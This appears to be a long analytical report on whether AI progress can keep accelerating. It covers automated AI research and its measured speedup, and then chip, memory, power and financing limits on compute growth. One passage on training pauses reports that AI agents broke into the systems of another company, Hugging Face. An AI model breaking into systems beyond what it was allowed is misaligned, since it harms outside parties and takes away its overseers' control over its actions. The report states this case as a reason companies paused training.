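Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds that published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1 and are very uncertain. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out that these estimates assume software improves only 3× a year, which is probably too slow. Ho's best guess is 10×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 50×. If research effort grows 3× a year, *r* is 1 when software improves 3× a year and 2.1 when it improves 10×. The ends of Ho's interval give 0.6 and 3.6.

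Ho still thinks an explosion is unlikely, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year at about 15 percent. Some of the measured progress came from using the same algorithms in larger training runs, so some of the gains attributed to researchers needed more compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* answers that larger runs might also make new kinds of algorithms useful, in which case past progress is a poor guide to whether an explosion will happen.

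Davidson and Houlden (2025) are more confident. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, they estimate a 60 percent chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten. Their estimates are judgments based on the same weak data. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that better models of past growth won't settle the question.

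### What developers report

Anthropic has published the most data about its own research. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* summarizes the figures from June 2026. Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems in May, up from a few percent before February 2025. Engineers added about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Anthropic says these figures probably overstate the gain, since more code isn't necessarily better.

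Research also requires choosing what to try. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made by Claude and by human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made better decisions than the humans half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), "leads" means that Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some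 that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

These measures show who does the work, but research could speed up by much more or much less than they suggest. If 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). But AI also helps with the tasks it doesn't lead. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that people have for years used older models to write code for newer ones, and that attempts to have AI train better AI had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

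### The threshold for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues used these reports to test whether the loop is already strong enough to speed up progress on its own, with compute and human staff held fixed. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The condition is

*r* × (rise in research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's data, in which a model gains about 6.5 points when its training compute grows by a factor of *e* (2.72). Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, and that software and research effort both grow 3× a year, so *r* is 1. A model that scores one point higher, as Claude Opus 4.8 does compared with Opus 4.7, must then raise research effort by at least 15 percent.

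They estimate the actual rise at 9 percent per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had found no clear productivity gain from AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain, which is about what 9 percent compounded over 16 points gives. Even 9 percent is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and human work is only one input to research. But it is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add more per point than the early ones did.

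The conclusion also depends on *r*. If software improves 10× a year, as Ho thinks, *r* rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Tom Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

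An acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose half of the compute in a training run goes to a process that AI can improve and half to one that it can't. Making the first process ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55 percent of the original, and no further improvement to that process can cut it below 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. Models might then improve quickly at programming and mathematics while progress on other work stayed slow.

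### Anthropic's faster progress

The best evidence that automated research is already speeding up progress comes from an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. METR had access to confidential research and results from unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR measured this with Anthropic's version of the Epoch index and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though it considers that figure uncertain.

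An effect of this size could offset a large slowdown in compute. If effective compute had been growing 15× a year, or 1.18 orders of magnitude, progress at 1.9 times that rate would add another 1.06 orders of magnitude a year. AI accounts for 80 percent of that increase, or 0.85, which is more than the 0.70 that training compute contributes when it grows 5× a year. AI's contribution would therefore maintain the earlier pace even if training compute stopped growing. At the low end of METR's interval, it would offset a fall in compute growth from 5× to 1.7× a year.

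That calculation assumes AI would find the same improvements without more compute, which METR's result can't show. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but training compute could have kept growing at its old rate. The AI systems that do the research and the experiments they run also need chips, so a shortage would slow them too. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next year, but it was studying a company whose supply of compute was growing quickly.

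Humans still direct AI research. METR concluded that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, but METR also saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double the gain reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

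If productivity rises 15 percent with each point, it doubles in about five points. The loop would have passed Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if the employees' answers reflected a real doubling of research effort and the internal model scored less than five points above Mythos 5. Neither condition is certain, but a gap of less than five points is plausible for models a few months apart. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, or 3.5 points every three months.

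The industry as a whole shows less sign of acceleration. Progress on the index sped up in 2024, from 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length to 14 for those that do. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar change in three of four measures, but the speedup seems to have come from the new reasoning methods, not from automated research. After that, the best scores rose at a steady rate. The website Globaia gives a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, compared with 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, a rise of about 19 points a year. This could be the start of a second acceleration, but the estimate depends on one new model, and Epoch AI sometimes revises scores by a few points.

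### AI that pays for its own compute

AI could also prevent the slowdown in compute growth by earning money for more chips. More capable models raise output, some of the extra income pays for compute, and that compute is used to develop still more capable models. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives an estimate of perhaps 5 to 20 years for loops outside algorithm research to have dramatic effects, because they involve building things, compared with months for the software loop.

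This loop has barely started in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by only 0.8 percent over the next three years. An increase that small would pay for very little of the growth in AI spending.

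The loop is much stronger within AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that these companies' revenue grows around 3× a year. If capability rises 14 points a year and is the only cause of this growth, each point brings about 8 percent more revenue. A company needs about 15 percent more effective compute to gain a point, so the extra revenue supplies roughly half of what a self-sustaining acceleration requires. The software loop, at 9 percent a point, supplies a little more than half. The two contributions add up in Cunningham and colleagues' model, so together they could be just enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

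Both figures are generous. Revenue also grows because companies find new customers for existing models, and much of the money for compute comes from investors, who may stop funding it before revenue catches up.

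## Can chips, power and sites be supplied fast enough?

Extra money buys more compute only if suppliers can make enough processors, memory and the packaging that joins them, and builders can finish sites with enough power. A shortage of any one of these delays the whole project. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of AI capacity costs $38 billion. At OpenAI's average compute per gigawatt for the end of 2025, that is enough to run about 900,000 H100-equivalents. In late 2026, memory seems to be the scarcest input, and some new sites are late. Even so, Nvidia's forecast suggests that the computing power it sells will grow about as fast in 2027 as worldwide sales of computing power have since 2024.

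### Processors and packaging

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, is expanding faster than ever. On its October earnings call, chief executive C.C. Wei said nearly 20 plants were under construction (transcript in 张, 2026, *台积电法说会*). Over the next few years, the company plans 13 plants in Taiwan for advanced chips and packaging, and five or six abroad. It expects yearly capacity for its newest process, 2-nanometer, to more than double in 2027.

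TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it has reached its target. But demand for the previous process, 3-nanometer, is so strong that the company is now building several more plants for it.

| 3-nanometer plant | Planned start of production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second plant | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional plant | First half of 2028 |
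| Japan, second plant | 2028 |

TSMC announced the additional Tainan plant in October 2026, about 15 to 20 months before production should start. A new plant in Arizona takes longer, about three years, so some capacity may arrive sooner than Edelman and Ho's argument about lead times implies. But TSMC may have planned the Tainan plant long before announcing it, and it already has workers and suppliers there. The company also described the supply of manufacturing equipment as tight, which limits how much faster it could build with more money.

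TSMC plans to spend a record $60 billion to $64 billion on new capacity in 2026, and analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion. That increase of about 20 percent is much smaller than the growth in Nvidia's sales. AI chip production can grow faster than TSMC's total output for a while by taking a larger share of it. But high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, already brings in 68 percent of the company's revenue, so it could grow by only about half by taking over everything else TSMC makes.

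Finished processors then need packaging, which was one of the main limits on chip production in 2024. Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers* notes that a packaging shortage can still delay deliveries when the chips are ready. In October, TSMC reported strong demand for its packaging technology, CoWoS, and promised customers enough capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

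Customers can also turn to Intel, which is preparing to increase production of its packaging technology for products due in 2027. When an analyst asked whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen Intel and couldn't get enough packaging, Wei hinted that it would. He probably wouldn't have done so if TSMC expected to have no spare capacity, so packaging may have become less scarce than memory.

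### Memory

AI processors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, the world's second-largest memory maker, supplies HBM to Nvidia. The company expects demand to exceed supply until 2030 (Ganglani, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*, 2026). It says the most advanced memory is hard to make and new plants take a long time to build (ServerNews, *SK Hynix*). SK Hynix broke ground on a plant in Indiana in August 2026 and expects it to become a key American source of HBM by 2030 (东方财富网, *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年*, 2026).

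SK Hynix is raising its investment from about $23 billion in 2025 to at least $30 billion in 2026, and expects to increase it significantly again in 2027. It has signed long-term contracts with 14 major customers, usually for five years. 聯合新聞網's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約* (2026) reports that customers have already bought all its output through 2029, but the signed contracts cover only a little more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

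SK Hynix's accounts are better evidence than its forecast, because a seller benefits when customers expect a shortage and sign longer contracts at higher prices. In the third quarter of 2026, the company's revenue was more than four times that of a year earlier, and its operating profit was 80 percent of revenue. Memory makers can't expand production that fast, so most of the increase must have come from higher prices and a shift to more expensive products. Such high margins show how scarce memory is now, but they also give every memory maker a strong reason to build more, which could end the shortage before 2030.

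AI companies can get some extra memory that would otherwise go to other buyers. SK Hynix expects to ship less memory for personal computers and phones as it concentrates on more profitable products. This lets the supply for AI grow faster than total memory production, but only until there is little left to divert.

Investors are less sure that the shortage will last. In late October, SK Hynix's shares were still more than 50 percent below their mid-year peak. Ganglani attributes the fall to fears that delays in building data centers and doubts about returns will slow AI spending. If data centers open late, their owners will need the memory later too.

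### What Nvidia has ordered

Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion at the end of April to $279 billion at the end of July and $390 billion at the end of October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear contracts for memory. A longer contract or a higher price raises the total even if Nvidia receives no more memory each year, so the 40 percent jump in one quarter doesn't mean that supply grew by 40 percent.

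The schedule of purchases says more about supply.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Purchases it has committed to |
|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 (to January 2027) | $69 billion |
| 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | $26 billion |

Nvidia's revenue should reach about $424 billion in fiscal 2027, and the company forecasts growth of about 75 percent in fiscal 2028, to roughly $740 billion. If its gross margin is 72 to 73 percent, as it expects, the goods it sells that year will cost $200 billion to $207 billion. That is about equal to the $203 billion of purchases due in the period. The comparison is rough because Nvidia will hold some of the components for later products, but it suggests the company has already reserved most of what it needs to meet its forecast.

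In August, customers' forecasts implied that demand for Nvidia's products would double, while Nvidia thought its suppliers could support growth of about 70 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026). Nvidia raised its forecast to 75 percent in November, partly because it expected to secure more manufacturing capacity. The gap between demand and supply may be smaller than these figures suggest, because buyers often ask for more than they need when they expect to receive only part of their order.

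If the chip performance a dollar buys keeps growing 1.49× a year, 75 percent revenue growth means about 2.6 times as much computing power (1.75 × 1.49), and a doubling of revenue would mean about 3 times as much. Nvidia's suppliers therefore seem to be holding growth below what customers want, but not below the recent 2.5× a year. Growth of 2.6× to 3× a year is still much slower than the 4× a year by which OpenAI's capacity has grown.

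### Buildings and power

Epoch AI estimates that companies can build a gigawatt-scale data center in about 2.1 years, and plans for a campus in Ohio fit that estimate. In August 2026, Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of the financing for nine buildings there, which OpenAI will lease and which total 4.25 gigawatts. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that each guarantee takes effect when its building is ready for use, and that Nvidia expects the first to take effect in fiscal 2029. Fiscal 2029 runs from February 2028 to January 2029, which is 18 to 29 months after the agreement.

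Nvidia's largest customers put its new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Chips that arrive at a finished building can therefore be in use quickly, but a late building can delay them by much more than a month.

The power grid expands more slowly than chip production or construction, with waits of five to ten years in Epoch AI's 2024 study. A company can build a gigawatt site in two years only where the grid has spare power or the company can generate its own. Building its own gas plant depends on turbine deliveries, and all large sites also need transformers and electricians. Average build times can understate these problems because they leave out projects that never got enough power to start.

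TSMC would be left with half-empty plants if its customers had nowhere to put their chips, so it has reason to check that they will. It has sent its own teams to look at the construction and power supply of American data centers. Wei reported that the results were good and that the cloud companies were well prepared, but he was speaking to TSMC's investors and gave no figures.

Microsoft, by contrast, didn't receive some of the capacity it expected to rent from specialist cloud companies between July and September. Its capital spending for the quarter was $45.2 billion instead of the $50 billion it had forecast, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026). That total includes some leases, so late capacity also delays spending. Microsoft now expects the missing capacity in the first half of 2027.

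As a result, Microsoft cut its annual forecast by $5 billion, or only about 3 percent, to $170 billion. It opened 24 data centers in the quarter, down from 31 in the previous one (Martin, 2026, *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*). Other companies may be affected too. IREN, a specialist cloud company, moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualized AI revenue into 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries*). It brought in $200 million in its latest quarter, or $800 million at an annual rate.

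Microsoft has also shifted its own spending toward equipment it can use quickly. About 75 percent now goes to short-lived assets, mainly chips, up from 50 percent a year earlier. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks make up 68 percent of the cost of a complete site. A company can spend a larger share than that on chips while it is filling existing buildings or renting space from others, but it eventually needs new buildings.

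Nvidia seems to expect a shortage of sites to limit its sales as well. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that land, power and building shells would be a priority in the company's future financing deals. Nvidia would have little reason to help finance sites if its customers could easily find enough themselves.

### Higher prices and less compute

A shortage can raise spending and slow the growth of compute at the same time. Suppose buyers paid $100 million for 1,000 servers last year. They want 2,000 this year, but manufacturers can make only 1,500, and competition among buyers raises the price by 20 percent. Spending rises by 80 percent, to $180 million, while the number of servers rises by only 50 percent. Someone who looked only at company accounts would think supply was growing much faster than it was.

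The price increase for AI chips can be hard to see because their performance also improves. The table starts from recent growth rates of 1.7× a year for hyperscalers' spending and 1.49× a year for performance per dollar, then adds a one-time price increase for the same hardware.

| Price increase from the shortage | Growth in performance per dollar | Growth in compute bought if spending grows 1.7× | Spending growth needed to buy 2.5× as much |
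|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49× | 2.5× | 1.7× |
| 10% | 1.35× | 2.3× | 1.8× |
| 20% | 1.24× | 2.1× | 2.0× |
| 50% | 0.99× | 1.7× | 2.5× |

A 50 percent rise in prices would cancel a year of improvement in chips, so compute would then grow only through higher spending. The effect would end when prices stopped rising, and prices could later fall if supply caught up.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that higher memory and storage costs would contribute to faster spending growth in the first half of 2027. Nvidia's customers have not yet paid the full increase in the cost of its components, because the company has kept to agreed prices on existing orders. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the current quarter, which means its costs would rise from about 25 cents per dollar of sales to 28 or 29. It plans to raise prices for fiscal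 2028 to recover some of the increase but hasn't said by how much.

The 2.6× calculated from Nvidia's forecast could therefore be too high. If 10 percentage points of the 75 percent growth in revenue came from higher prices for the same hardware, the computing power sold would grow about 2.5×. If those prices rose by 20 percent, the computing power sold would grow about 2.2×.

### Limits set by decision

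Governments and developers can also choose to slow the growth of compute. So far, their choices seem to have affected where chips go and how developers use them more than how many the industry makes.

US export controls keep many of the best chips out of China, which reduces the compute available to Chinese developers. For the quarter ending in January 2027, Nvidia assumes no revenue from data center computing products in China, yet it expects total revenue to grow by about 12 percent from the quarter before. While chips are scarce, other customers can buy those that China can't. The controls would reduce world sales much more than they do now if supply exceeded demand elsewhere.

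Permit problems and local opposition can delay particular sites. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) reports that electricity shortages and opposition from residents have obstructed several data center projects, and suggests that Microsoft's delays may reflect such problems, though Microsoft hasn't given a cause. A pause on grid approvals, like the one Texas introduced for data centers in August 2026, delays projects that still need a connection. Since large sites take about two years to build, a short pause would have little effect on capacity opening in 2027. A long pause could push construction into other states or lead developers to build their own power plants.

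Training pauses work differently, because the chips already exist. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI went further in September and paused training and other work that involved tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

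None of these pauses stopped the companies' suppliers. Nvidia's data center revenue rose 21 percent from the July quarter to the October quarter, and hyperscalers' capital spending rose 22 percent in the third quarter. A developer can use chips from a paused training run to serve customers, unless the pause covers that work too. But a long pause would delay the next record in training compute, and someone who saw only the list of the largest models could mistake the delay for a chip shortage.

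### Signs of a supply limit

If compute growth slows in 2027, several measurements could help show whether suppliers couldn't deliver enough or customers had stopped wanting more.

| Measurement | If supply is the limit | If demand is weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Memory prices and chip rents | Stay high or rise | Fall |
| Orders | Customers wait for deliveries | Customers cancel or postpone |
| Installed chips | Almost all are busy | Some stand idle |
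| Spending on chips | Keeps rising but buys less compute per dollar than expected | Rises more slowly or falls |

In late 2026, the first two measurements point to a supply limit. Rents for AI chips have risen this year, memory makers earn unusually high margins, and Nvidia can't fill all the orders its customers want to place. The last measurement is less clear, because Nvidia has absorbed part of the increase in memory costs and its new prices don't start until fiscal 2028.

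Unused capacity would show where the limit is. If powered buildings stand empty, their owners can't get enough chips or memory. If chips sit in storage, their owners lack the buildings, power or workers to install them. Building more memory plants or power plants would help only where memory or power is what's missing.

The strongest evidence of a supply limit would be several quarters in which the amount of computing power sold grew much less than 2.5× a year while spending still grew by 70 percent or more and rents stayed high. If memory prices and rents fell as growth in computing power slowed, weak demand would be the more likely cause.

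## Can revenue and borrowing pay for further growth?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta can probably pay for the growth they plan for 2027. Their cash from operations now roughly equals their capital spending, two of them hold large savings, and lenders still buy their bonds. They would find it much harder to keep growing their spending at the recent rate until 2029, because that rate is about 70 percent a year, far faster than their cash from operations has grown.

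### What the companies spend

The four companies' capital spending was $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about a tenth of all the capital spending in their history. By Fitzgerald's count, that equals 84 percent of what they spent in all of 2024, so their 2024 total was about $250 billion. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, which is 2.9 times the 2024 total, or growth of 1.7× a year since 2024.

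| Company | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in October | Outlook for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $36 billion | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | "meaningfully more" |
| Alphabet | $24 billion | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | "increase significantly" |
| Microsoft | $35 billion | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | faster growth in the first half |
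| Meta | $19 billion | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | "investing aggressively" |

None of them has given a figure for 2027. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, promised details with the next quarterly results, as TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026) reports. Meta (2026) said it was still working on its budget.

Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion together. PIMCO (2026), an investment manager, reports that analysts in May expected $870 billion from the five largest hyperscalers. Even $1 trillion would be only 37 percent more than in 2026. If the performance a dollar buys rises 1.49×, the capacity they add would grow about 2× instead of the recent 2.5×. But Nvidia forecasts revenue growth of 75 percent over almost the same period. For both forecasts to be right, other buyers would have to increase their spending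 much faster than the hyperscalers, or chips would have to take a larger share of the hyperscalers' budgets.

Published totals for the same period often differ because of leases. Under a finance lease, a company pays for a building or machine over most of its useful life, much like buying it with a loan. Microsoft's $45.2 billion total includes these leases and was 30 percent higher than a year earlier. 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cash spending more than doubled, to $39.4 billion. If Fitzgerald had used that cash figure, his growth figure for the four companies would have been over 100 percent instead of 84 percent.

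Totals for 2025 have similar problems. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) puts Amazon's third-quarter spending at $34.2 billion, about $2 billion less than Fitzgerald's growth rate implies. Some totals rely on forecasts the companies made before the year ended. In October 2025, Amazon expected to spend about $125 billion that year, and Alphabet expected to spend $91 billion to $93 billion, according to Expansión's *Alphabet supera los 100,000 mdd en un solo trimestre por primera vez* (2025). Other totals add Oracle, or use Microsoft's fiscal year, which ends in June.

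An accounting change can look like a spending cut. In July 2026, Microsoft lowered its capital spending forecast for the year from $190 billion to $175 billion but said its plans hadn't changed. CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise* explains that the company had begun to spread long data center leases over 25 years instead of 15, which lowers the capital spending it reports. The later cut to $170 billion did reflect a delay.

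Amazon's forecast of $220 billion for 2026 may be too low. Subtracting the other three companies' spending from Fitzgerald's total leaves about $180 billion for Amazon in the first nine months. To match its forecast, Amazon would have to spend about half as much in the fourth quarter as in the third. Its forecast counts only cash, while Fitzgerald includes finance leases, so the different definitions may explain some of the gap.

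### Cash from operations

The four companies' combined free cash flow for the twelve months to September 2026 was $62 billion, down from $151 billion for the twelve months to June and $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in.

Amazon's widely quoted free cash flow of −$42.4 billion covers twelve months, not one quarter. In that time, Amazon took in $168.3 billion from operations and spent $210.7 billion on property and equipment, after sales and incentives (Amazon, 2026). Twelve-month free cash flow has fallen quickly, from $1.2 billion in March (Amazon, 2026) to −$7.6 billion by June (Amazon's *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*, 2026).

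Alphabet's free cash flow for the third quarter was −$9.1 billion. Without a $5.2 billion payment for a European Commission fine, reported in IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026), it would have been about −$4 billion. Meta's free cash flow was −$2.1 billion, down from the $10.6 billion that Meta (2025) reported a year earlier. Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6 billion, but 27 percent lower than a year before, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft опубликовала квартальный отчёт*. Microsoft expects it to stay positive for the fiscal year to June 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*.

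Net income is a poor guide to how much the companies can spend. Alphabet earned $112 billion in the second quarter, but its free cash flow was negative for the first time since it went public. Financial Express' *Google earnings fine print* (2026) explains that $99 billion of its income came from gains on investments, mainly its stakes in Anthropic and SpaceX. Alphabet can't buy chips with those gains unless it sells the shares or borrows against them, and the gains can disappear. In the third quarter, it lost $8.7 billion on its investments.

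At recent rates, the four companies take in about $700 billion a year from operations. This is Amazon's figure for the past twelve months plus four times the other three companies' third-quarter figures. The table assumes that this total grows 25 percent a year. In one scenario, capital spending keeps growing 70 percent a year, and in the other, it reaches $1 trillion in 2027 and then grows 25 percent a year.

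| Year | Cash from operations | Spending at 70% growth | Shortfall | Spending on the slower path | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $700 billion | $730 billion | $30 billion | $730 billion | $30 billion |
| 2027 | $875 billion | $1,240 billion | $370 billion | $1,000 billion | $125 billion |
| 2028 | $1,090 billion | $2,110 billion | $1,020 billion | $1,250 billion | $160 billion |
| 2029 | $1,370 billion | $3,590 billion | $2,220 billion | $1,560 billion | $200 billion |

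The companies could cover the shortfalls on the slower path. Alphabet and Meta alone hold $348 billion in cash and securities, though each company has to fund its own plans. At 70 percent growth, the four would have to raise about $1 trillion in 2028 and twice that in 2029. On the slower path, they would add about 1.9 times as much capacity each year as the year before (1.25 × 1.49), so compute would still grow quickly, though more slowly than now.

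Even 25 percent growth in cash from operations may be too optimistic. Amazon's rose 29 percent, but Meta's third-quarter figure rose only 9 percent and Alphabet's fell. The older businesses that produce most of this cash are also growing more slowly. Google Search revenue growth fell from 19 percent in the first quarter to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Microsoft's revenue from devices and Windows licenses for new computers fell 22 percent, which its chief executive, Satya Nadella, blamed on high prices caused by the memory shortage. AI spending helped cause that shortage, so it is reducing revenue from a business that helps fund it.

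### Bonds, shares and leases

Alphabet raised $41 billion in the third quarter, more than four times its cash shortfall, by selling $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares. Analysts expect its free cash flow to remain negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Meta plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to raise capital. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company hadn't yet used its access to debt markets.

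PIMCO counted about $136 billion of new hyperscaler bonds by May 2026, already more than in all of 2025, and another $58 billion of debt tied to data centers. Debt is still a light burden for most of these companies. Exame's *Amazon tem margem recorde e AWS acelera* (2026) reports that Amazon's quarterly interest costs rose from $538 million to $1.7 billion in a year. That is still only about 6 percent of its operating income.

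Smaller AI companies rely more on private credit, which is lending by investment funds rather than banks or bond markets. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that outstanding private loans to AI-related companies total over $200 billion and could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. The loans last 4.7 years on average, so a borrower whose chips stop earning money after four years could still owe money on them.

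Leases add obligations that don't yet appear as debt. A company records a lease on its balance sheet when it gets the use of the building, which may be years after it signs. In May, PIMCO found $822 billion of hyperscaler leases that weren't yet on balance sheets, up from $675 billion in February. At the end of June, Microsoft alone had $329 billion in leases that hadn't started, though some depend on conditions not yet met. Leasing partly explains why Microsoft's free cash flow is still positive, because the landlord pays for construction and Microsoft pays rent later.

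Companies can also share ownership of a site with outside investors. Meta will pay about $8 billion, or 20 percent, of the expected $41 billion cost of data centers in Louisiana and Texas, and other investors will provide the rest. Meta will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. This arrangement, called off-balance-sheet finance, lets Meta build about five times as much with the same upfront money. But Meta will have to pay rent even if it earns less from the sites than it expects.

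Purchase commitments are promises to buy chips, power or other supplies in future years. Alphabet had $924 billion of them at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that hadn't started and other obligations. *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026) gives $811 billion for the end of June, though that total may not cover the same items. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the commitments extend past 2031. Alphabet pays as suppliers deliver, so it doesn't owe this money yet.

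Circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers, also makes demand harder to judge. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, the developer can spend it on rented computing power, and the cloud company can use that income to buy the chip maker's chips. All three companies then appear to be doing more business, even though no user of AI has paid anything. PIMCO warns that this can keep a boom going for a time but can't replace demand from paying customers.

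### Counting revenue once

The three largest cloud businesses had about $110 billion of revenue in the third quarter, or $440 billion at an annual rate. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, brought in $46.0 billion, Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion and Google Cloud $30.7 billion. A year earlier, the total was about $71 billion, so annualized revenue has risen by about $157 billion. Many of the services they sell, such as storage and databases, aren't AI, and Google Cloud's revenue now includes sales of its own chips.

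Epoch AI's figure of $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic's annualized revenue in August is less certain, because both companies are private and many reports of their revenue rely on unnamed sources. Annualized revenue is revenue from a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year, so it can be much higher than what a fast-growing company has earned over the past year.

Adding the developers' revenue to the cloud companies' revenue would count some money twice. If a customer pays OpenAI $100 and OpenAI pays a cloud company $60 for computing power, the two companies together report $160 of revenue, but the customer has spent only $100. The overlap is large. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic's third-quarter spending comes to nearly $40 billion at an annual rate. If all of that went to the three largest clouds, the combined revenue from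 other customers would be about $455 billion, not $545 billion.

Cloud companies also resell the developers' models. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, both Amazon and Anthropic may report revenue from the same purchase, and Anthropic may pay Amazon some of its share for computing power. Developers can also pay their cloud bills with money from investors. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in 2026, enough to cover more than a year of compute at its third-quarter rate of spending.

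### What $700 billion of assets must earn

Suppose the hyperscalers buy $700 billion of AI infrastructure, slightly less than their total capital spending for 2026. At Alphabet, about 65 percent of spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to last six years, and the rest goes to data centers, which it expects to last 7 to 40 years. If all the hyperscalers split their spending this way, they would spend $455 billion on equipment that lasts six years and $245 billion on buildings, which we assume last 20.

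They want a 10 percent yearly return before tax, and running costs such as electricity, staff and sales take 40 percent of revenue. For an asset that costs *C*, lasts *n* years and must return *r* a year, the level yearly payment is

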